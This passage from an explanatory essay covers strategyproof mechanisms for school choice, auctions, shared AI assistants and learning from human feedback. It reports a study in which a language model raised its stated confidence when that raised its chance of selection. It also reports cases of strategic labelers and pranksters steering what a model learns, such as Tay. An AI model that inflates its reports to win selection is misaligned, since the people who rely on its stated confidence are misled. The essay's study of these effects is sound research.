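These figures measure the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order, not the share of lists that were false. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so an error of 4.2% means about one wrong pair for every four lists. At most about a quarter of the lists could therefore have been false, and fewer if some had several wrong pairs.

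The most effective prompt explained that a rejection only sends an application to another school, and that the list determines the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they consider the student. Similar explanations have had mixed results with people. Asking the models to trace the rounds of deferred acceptance or think about the other students made their choices worse overall. Similarly, people sometimes become less truthful when they learn more about the procedure or the competition.

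The effect of risk aversion could matter for personal assistants. Zhu and colleagues told the model that it would pay only $4 for an even chance of winning $10. Because DA is strategyproof, even a very cautious student has no reason to misorder schools. But if assistants react the same way to users' descriptions of themselves, someone who mentions that she dislikes risk could end up with a list that misstates her preferences.

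Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategyproof version of DA, in which the models mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given school was their favorite among those left. Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions, and the other three models made 3 errors in 577. These are error rates per decision, not per pair of schools, so they don't show whether the questions made the models more truthful.

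In sealed-bid second-price auctions for objects worth up to $49, the language models bid an average of $0.50 to $5.30 less than the object was worth to them, depending on the model. In an ascending clock auction, the gap was $0.10 to $1.20. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions.

The models' most common written plan was to bid slightly below the object's value to keep a profit. This makes sense if winners pay their own bids, but not if they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have used one familiar strategy in all three auctions, as some of Cason and Plott's human subjects may have done in their pricing task.

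Users may not be able to tell from a model's explanation whether it has understood the rules. When the prompt explained that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. However, none of the 600 plans the models wrote in that condition repeated this reason. Other prompts made the models write more about worst cases or competitors without improving their bids.

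Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and report that those already close to truthful play had little room to improve. They add that a model can still make errors when it misinterprets a description.

The choice of model can matter even when the mechanism and instructions stay the same. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two Llama models in a bidding task where the true value was 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100, and its winning bid was truthful only once. Both models produced efficient outcomes every time, so an organizer who looked only at the outcomes would have missed the difference. Thirty runs of one task are weak evidence about either model in general.

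An early run of the same experiment made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was. The software recorded the first number in the model's answer as its bid, but that was sometimes a step number in its reasoning. A real assistant could fail similarly by working out the right preference list and then submitting a different one.

### Whether the model has understood the person

A real assistant has to work out what a person wants before it can report it. In the auctions in *InfoBid* (2025), language models bid exactly their estimated value when they had full information about what an object was worth. In some conditions with partial information, they bid below their estimate to avoid overpaying. An assistant that is similarly unsure what its user wants could misjudge her preferences and also report something other than its best guess.

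Suppose a model correctly infers the full preference order of 70% of its users, and submits the order it inferred 95% of the time. If the two errors are independent and never cancel out, it submits a correct list for about 67% of users (0.70 × 0.95). Always submitting the inferred order would raise this to only 70%, while inferring every user's order correctly would raise it to 95%. The 70% is invented, but the example shows why a model with a high truth-telling rate in an experiment can still be an unreliable proxy.

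A strategyproof mechanism doesn't correct this kind of misunderstanding. Suppose a family prefers A, then B, then C, but the assistant concludes that the family prefers C, then A, then B. If C admits the child, DA assigns the child to the family's last choice, even if A would also have admitted them. Misunderstandings may also do more harm than the misreports people make themselves. People mostly misorder or leave out schools they have little chance of getting into, so many of their misreports don't affect the assignment. A model that has misunderstood a family is just as likely to be wrong about schools the child could get into.

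Course allocation is a natural use for a language model proxy. A student could tell the model in one sentence that she would take any two of three morning courses but not all three, which she could not express on the form in Budish and Kessler's experiment. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose such a proxy in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*. They report that their system increases the total value of what participants receive and reduces their mental effort. They also call for careful testing before a school relies on it, like the testing done on the mechanism that Wharton adopted.

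An increase in value is encouraging, but a proxy could get many preferences wrong and still do better than a tired student filling in a long form. A more direct test of the proxy's accuracy would ask students to choose between pairs of complete schedules, as Budish and Kessler did, and check how often the proxy would have made the same choice. The students should choose without seeing the proxy's answers, since some might accept a confident suggestion without thinking about it.

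Language models used in place of survey respondents can reproduce the spread of opinion in some groups when researchers give them demographic details, according to a review by Hoshino and colleagues. But other studies found that the models' answers exaggerated stereotypes, varied less than people's and matched some racial and income groups poorly. A proxy that fills gaps in a conversation by assuming that a person wants what similar people usually want could make the same mistakes, and would serve people with unusual preferences worst. Asking more questions should help, although each question takes some of the time the proxy is supposed to save.

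### Cheap strategic advice

Language models could also affect misreporting by advising people who fill in their own lists. In the experiments described here, the models made the reports themselves and did not advise real families, so we have to infer the likely effects of such advice from simulations and from how people respond to other advice.

Under IA, easy access to skilled advice would probably increase misreporting. An assistant could give anyone, in seconds, the kind of advice that Boston's parents' group worked out at its meetings. Families who now report truthfully and lose seats to better-informed neighbors might gain the most. But if only some families use a good assistant, the gap between informed and uninformed families could widen.

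The advice might also be worse than the simulations suggest. Hoshino and colleagues' models had access to everyone's preferences and priorities, whereas a family's assistant would have to forecast them, and many families might receive the same forecast. Suppose schools A and B have 50 seats each and admit students by lottery. Last year 150 families listed A first and 40 listed B first, so B looked safe. Preferences are the same this year, but 60 of the families who prefer A follow an assistant's advice to list B first. B now has 100 applicants and admits 50%, while A has 90 and admits 56%, so the 60 families have given up their favorite school for one that is harder to get into.

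Under DA with no cap on list length, good advice doesn't have this problem, because the best advice is the same for every family and stays right however many others follow it. An assistant could also address a particular worry, such as a parent's fear that listing a fourth choice will cause the district to send her child there. This should reduce misreporting if the assistant recognizes the mechanism and the parent believes its advice. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that organizers publish clear accounts of how their mechanisms work, so that language models can use them.

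Either condition could fail. Many Israeli psychology applicants passed up funding despite repeated official advice to be truthful, and Gemini often misreported under TTC even when it had the full rules. An assistant that confuses DA with IA could give the same bad advice to thousands of families, who might otherwise have made different mistakes or none.

In elections with ranked ballots, an assistant could find false rankings that would help a voter but that few voters would discover themselves. A single voter has almost no chance of changing the result, so the advice would matter mainly if many voters with similar preferences followed it. An assistant used by many of them could make it easier for them to coordinate, even without a campaign to organize them.

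## Incentive guarantees or observed behavior as the guide for AI assistants

An AI assistant may run the heating in a shared house, schedule a team's meetings or plan a trip for a group of friends. A company may train it on feedback from thousands of people who disagree. In each case, the designer has to choose a rule for asking people what they want and combining their answers. The designer can choose a rule with a proven guarantee, such as strategyproofness, or study how people actually answer and pick the rule that works best in practice.

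Suppose an assistant sets the temperature for three housemates. Ana wants 18 degrees, Ben wants 20 and Carla wants 25. The assistant could use the average or the median of their answers.

| Answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All three are truthful | 21 | 20 |
| Carla claims to want 30 | 22.7 | 20 |
| Ben says 23 by mistake | 22 | 23 |

Carla can gain by lying under the average but not under the median, which she can move only by naming a temperature below 20. For preferences like these, the median is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying. But that guarantee doesn't prevent harm from mistakes. The median would stay at 20 if Carla said 30 by accident, but it doesn't absorb errors by Ben, who is in the middle. If he is off by three degrees, the median moves the full three degrees, while the average moves only one.

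Suppose each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the actual temperature and their ideal one. If everyone reports their ideal accurately, the household's total discomfort is 26 under the average rule and 29 under the median rule. The total rises to about 34 if Carla manipulates the average, and to 38 if Ben's mistake moves the median. The better rule therefore depends on how often people like Carla lie and how often people like Ben get their own preferences wrong.

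### Assistants that serve several people

*Assistance games* are a common model of how an AI system can learn what a person wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes them as games in which a person and an assistant maximize the same reward. The assistant doesn't know at the start what the person finds rewarding and has to work it out. Since they share a reward, the person has no reason to mislead the assistant.

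*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to an assistant that serves several people, called principals. The assistant watches each person act, infers what they want, and tries to maximize the total benefit to all of them. Because each person cares only about their own benefit, they may gain by acting as though they had different preferences. If the assistant's later actions matter much more to people than their own actions while it watches, Gibbard's theorem on voting applies. Under that theorem, any rule that doesn't use chance can be manipulated unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

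The median avoids this result because the housemates' preferences lie on a single scale. Few of an assistant's tasks are that simple. A follow-up paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a common method of learning from demonstrations is easy to manipulate. A computer can quickly find the most misleading demonstration, which typically exaggerates what the person likes or dislikes. The paper compares this to the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

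Fickinger and colleagues propose to make lying costly by learning from actions that matter to the people who take them. Person i then chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximize

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

where Rᵢ is the value to that person, g is what the assistant does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, and β is the weight of the demonstration itself. If values are whole numbers no higher than M, a β above M leaves no reason to mislead. Any demonstration other than the person's favorite costs at least β, and the assistant's response can't make up for it.

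Each housemate could control the thermostat for a few days while the assistant watches, and the assistant would then set it to the average of the temperatures they chose. Suppose every degree away from 25 bothers Carla equally. For each degree she exaggerates, she is one degree too hot on her own days, and the house is a third of a degree closer to her ideal on each later day. She gains by exaggerating if the assistant will be in charge for more than three days for each day she demonstrates, and most assistants would be in charge for far longer. If small deviations hardly bother her, a small exaggeration benefits her even sooner. For values that aren't whole numbers, the proof requires a minimum gap between a person's best choice and the next best, and the required β grows as that gap shrinks.

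Demonstrations can still help when β is too small for a full guarantee. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken by lottery, and each voter's values for the options add up to 1. If a voter's second and third choices get one vote each from the other two people, a truthful vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice, worth u₂, makes it win, so she gains by lying if u₂ is above 1/3. If she also receives the option she votes for once, as a demonstration, a truthful vote is worth u₁ + 1/3 and a lie is worth 2u₂. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying is better from 1/3 to 1/9.

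An honest demonstration may also reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues design a procedure that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which gives people a reason to reveal their other choices. With M options, the best possible total value can still exceed the procedure's total by a factor that grows roughly as √(M log M).

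### Learning from many people's feedback

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human labelers compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelers can manipulate two methods designed for cases where their preferences differ.

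One of their examples can be illustrated with two labelers, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With truthful feedback, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the method picks A. If the detail-focused labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and its total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, which gives her 0.75 instead of 0.5 and leaves the other labeler with nothing. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can eliminate almost all the benefit to the group.

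Guaranteeing that labelers can't gain by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce the benefit to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten labelers. This follows from the same theorem, because following one labeler or choosing between two fixed options can be terrible for the group.

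They then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption. It estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median across labelers for each quality. It then picks the behavior with the best worst-case result, given the possible errors in the estimates. Their upper limit on what a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The loss to the group also approaches zero as the numbers of labelers and comparisons per labeler grow. But the extra assumption is strong, because it requires the model to be able to adjust each quality independently of the others. This is impossible in the example, where the more detailed response is also less warm.

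*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that are exactly strategyproof, including one that answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because only the direction of a preference counts, not its strength. The paper also shows that a single model can reproduce this lottery's average result, or come as close to it as desired.

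This rule can lose much of the possible benefit because it ignores how strong people's preferences are. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from one answer, and a tenth gains 100 from the other. The best total is 100, but the lottery follows the tenth person only one time in ten and achieves about 18 on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad such cases can get. They also used people's actual choices in four areas to measure the loss, which was 15.7% of the best possible benefit in allocating kidneys, 26.0% in choosing chatbot responses, 31.0% in distributing donated food and 41.8% in dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. Losses were larger where people were more evenly divided.

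These losses may overstate what a designer gives up by choosing the guarantee, because the benchmark uses everyone's estimated preferences, including their strength, as though people would report them honestly. A real assistant that gave more weight to stronger preferences would reward people for exaggerating.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, becomes strategyproof under ideal conditions. This seems to conflict with earlier research, cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which found that labelers can gain by misreporting. In that research, RLHF works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher people rank it. But the ideal conditions are demanding, because labelers must choose with perfect consistency, the training questions must match those the model later faces, and the model must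 give each answer about as often as labelers would. The proof no longer applies if a company makes its model always give the highest-scoring answer.

### The case for guarantees

Manipulable rules can harm people who don't know how to manipulate them. When Carla exaggerates, Ana and Ben end up further from the temperature they want. If all three knew how to manipulate the rule and the thermostat ran from 10 to 30, Ana would report 10, Ben 20 and Carla 30, and the average would be 20, the same as the median. Much of the unfairness therefore comes from differences in who knows how to manipulate the rule, as in Boston, where a parents' group helped its members choose better school lists.

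A guarantee doesn't remove all such differences, since some people also make more mistakes than others, but the damage can be modest. Under deferred acceptance (DA), few Hungarian applicants lost anything by passing up a tuition waiver. Families in New Haven, under a mechanism much like immediate acceptance (IA), did far worse than they would have if well informed. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but they support using a rule under which people at least don't have to predict what others will do.

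An incentive guarantee also lets a company safely tell all its users to state what they want, because no user will lose by following this advice, even if others ignore it. Under a manipulable rule, if Carla asked an assistant that also serves Ana and Ben what to claim, the best advice for her would harm the other two.

Safe advice is useful only if people follow it, and many Israeli psychology applicants did not. Honesty may also be good practical advice under a manipulable rule if profitable lies are rare and hard to find, but the company would have to withdraw the advice if somebody found an easy way to profit from lying.

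Adaptation is the strongest reason to prefer guarantees for AI systems. People may answer honestly at first only because they haven't yet learned the rule, and software can learn it for them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked a language model how confident it was in fixed answers. When reporting higher confidence improved the chance of selection, its reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral question, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. A payment rule that rewarded accuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The study measured reports of confidence rather than preferences, but the model changed its reports as soon as it read the new incentives, without weeks of practice or advice from others.

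Featherstone and Niederle found that even with plenty of feedback and repetition, subjects in simple markets failed to reach equilibria that required them to misreport. This weakens the argument about adaptation where people answer for themselves, but software that answers for them may soon adapt better. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a test of 600 elections in which researchers know every profitable false ballot in advance. A test like this could show whether models are learning to find the profitable ballots, and how often they try a false ballot that doesn't help.

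### The case for going by behavior

People misreport even under strategyproof rules, so a guarantee about incentives doesn't ensure honest answers. The guarantee helps only with people who know what they want and would otherwise have a reason to hide it. People with nothing to gain from misreporting still give inconsistent answers. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people changed their answers on 6.9% of repeated questions.

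Defenders of guarantees can reply that most misreports under DA are harmless, often because they involve schools the student couldn't get into anyway, but the same may not be true for assistants. If an assistant follows the median answer, an error is harmless only when it leaves the median unchanged. If it follows a randomly chosen person, any error by that person counts. If it serves only one person, no other answers can offset the error. Designers therefore need to know the share of consequential misreports under their own rule and can't rely on the share found in school choice.

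Requiring incentive guarantees also rules out mechanisms that could make people better off. Dur and Morrill (2018), in *What You Don't Know Can Help You in School Assignment*, note that no strategyproof mechanism can improve on DA for some students without making others worse off. They prove that a manipulable mechanism, DA with a limit of two applications per student, can do so if students strategize well, because it always has an equilibrium that is better for some students and worse for none. The limit makes students choose carefully where to apply, so fewer of them push others out of places they won't keep themselves.

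But this gain exists only in an equilibrium that students may never reach. Featherstone and Niederle's results and the mistaken beliefs of families in New Haven both give reason to doubt that they will. A designer who rejects guarantees because people don't behave as theory predicts can't then assume that they will find the right equilibrium.

The 1/k result is also weak evidence against guarantees. It describes the worst possible pattern of disagreement, and anyone who judges rules by ordinary behavior should also judge their losses in ordinary cases. The losses of about 16–42% in Wojtowicz and colleagues' data are more relevant, and they are large enough to matter. A designer who chooses a manipulable rule to avoid them has to believe that strategic answers would cause smaller losses.

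The most direct evidence for this view is that people sometimes answer honestly under manipulable rules. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance produced more truthful lists than standard deferred acceptance in one experiment, though not among parents in England. Language models were mostly truthful under both. But a high truth-telling rate describes particular people at a particular time, and it may not last if someone publishes a guide to gaming the rule or builds one into an app.

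### Positions in between

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a standard for large groups that falls between a full incentive guarantee and none. Telling the truth must be approximately a best report once enough people take part, and the possible gain from lying must shrink toward zero as the group grows. Under this standard, a report is evaluated by its average result, given how likely the others' various reports are, rather than by its result against every combination they might submit.

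A market mechanism meets this standard if people who take prices, or something like prices, as given could not gain by lying. IA fails no matter how many families apply, because a family that takes its chances of admission as given can still do better by moving a popular school down its list. But giving up exact strategyproofness can make other goals achievable. *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* proposes a variant of DA that approaches efficiency, stability and truthful incentives together as the market grows. The variant performed well in a simulation based on New York City data.

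The average temperature also becomes harder for one person to manipulate in a large group. If 3,000 residents share a heating system, one who exaggerates their preference by 5 degrees moves the average by less than 0.002 degrees. But if a tenth of them do the same, the average moves by half a degree. The standard covers only what one person can gain alone, so it offers little protection against a campaign, or against an assistant that gives the same advice to thousands of users.

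In *Obvious manipulations*, Troyan and Morrill (2020) focus on how easy a profitable lie is to notice. They call a profitable lie obvious if either its worst or its best possible result is better than the corresponding result of telling the truth. Immediate acceptance (IA) has obvious manipulations. A family with top priority at its second choice might get its last choice if it lists its favorite first, but it can guarantee the second choice by listing that first.

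The average temperature fails this test too. If the thermostat runs from 10 to 30, the worst case for Carla is both housemates saying 10. The average is then 15 if she tells the truth and 16.7 if she claims 30. The lie improves her worst case however many people live in the house, so the average has an obvious manipulation even though it meets the standard for large groups. That standard allows lies that gain very little, while this test allows lies that are hard to see. For a building with 3,000 residents, the size of the gain seems more important, although many residents might find an obvious lie.

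Several well-known voting rules have no obvious manipulations, although *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) shows that *k-approval*, in which each voter approves a fixed number of options, can have them. As *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) explains, relying on this property assumes that people lie only when a lie is obviously better and otherwise tell the truth. This assumption fits people poorly under deferred acceptance (DA), where many misreport even though no lie can help them. It is also risky for AI assistants, because a program that simulates thousands of cases can find profitable lies that no person would notice.

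Other researchers rank manipulable rules by how vulnerable they are to manipulation. In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, Pathak and Sönmez (2011) developed such a comparison after Chicago officials replaced the mechanism for selective high schools in the middle of an admissions round in 2009. A ranking helps when no acceptable rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't show how often people would misreport under each rule or how much harm their misreports would do.

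Designers can test a rule on people before using it, as Wharton did with its course allocation mechanism. For the heating system, they could assign each participant an ideal temperature and pay more the closer the result comes to it. Testing both the average and the median as rules would show how often participants lie, how often they make mistakes, and how much each harms the group. The designers should also let participants use an AI model to choose their answers, since an unaided person's honest answer is little evidence of what that person's software would do.

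### How an assistant differs from a school match

An assistant deals with the same people repeatedly, so even a small gain from lying can add up. Carla's claim brings the house 1.7 degrees closer to her ideal every day of the winter. People also have time to notice how the assistant responds. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that navigation platforms such as Waze collect feedback continually, and that most methods for combining repeated feedback assume it is honest. People's preferences may also change over time, which makes a lie hard to distinguish from a change of mind.

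Misreporting doesn't always help people who interact repeatedly. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyzes two parties who repeatedly choose which of a model's outputs it should learn from, and proves that neither can improve its own long-run result by misreporting. The proof covers only two parties and one way of combining their choices, so it doesn't establish the same result for a household or for thousands of labelers.

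An assistant can also learn from what people do. If Ben says 23 but turns the heating down to 20 every evening, his behavior is probably the better guide. But once people know that the assistant learns from their behavior, they can change it to influence the assistant. Carla can turn the thermostat up to make a point, and the heat will hardly affect her if she is about to leave the house. Companies that learn from the general public have few ways to check for this. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts and performance tests, which companies use with hired labelers, are not feasible with ordinary anonymous users.

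An assistant can ask people to confirm their answers, which school districts rarely do with families. Asking Ben whether he would really prefer 23 to 20 may correct an error that the median can't. This works best with a strategyproof rule. If the assistant uses the average and tells Carla what the others want before asking her to confirm, it helps her work out which false answer would benefit her most. If it uses the median, telling her is harmless as long as the others' answers are final. If everyone can keep revising, people may give false early answers to influence later ones, much as students can when they apply to one school at a time under DA. The incentive guarantee therefore has to cover the whole conversation, including the follow-up questions.

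Most decisions an assistant makes are also less important than a school place. When little is at stake, people have less reason to lie but also less reason to answer carefully, so mistakes are likely to be the bigger problem in a household. The case for incentive guarantees is stronger for feedback that trains a model for millions of users. Each comparison still matters little to most labelers, but a company or political group could gain a great deal by influencing the model, and could hire people or run software to do so.

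There is almost no direct evidence on how people report preferences to a shared assistant, one that combines their answers with other people's. Fickinger and colleagues used simulated people, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved theorems, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices that other researchers had collected. None of them tested whether people would try to manipulate such an assistant. Nobody seems to have measured how often people mislead one, how often they do so by accident, or how many of these misreports change what it does. It is also unclear whether follow-up questions would reduce the errors or lead people to agree with whatever the assistant suggests.
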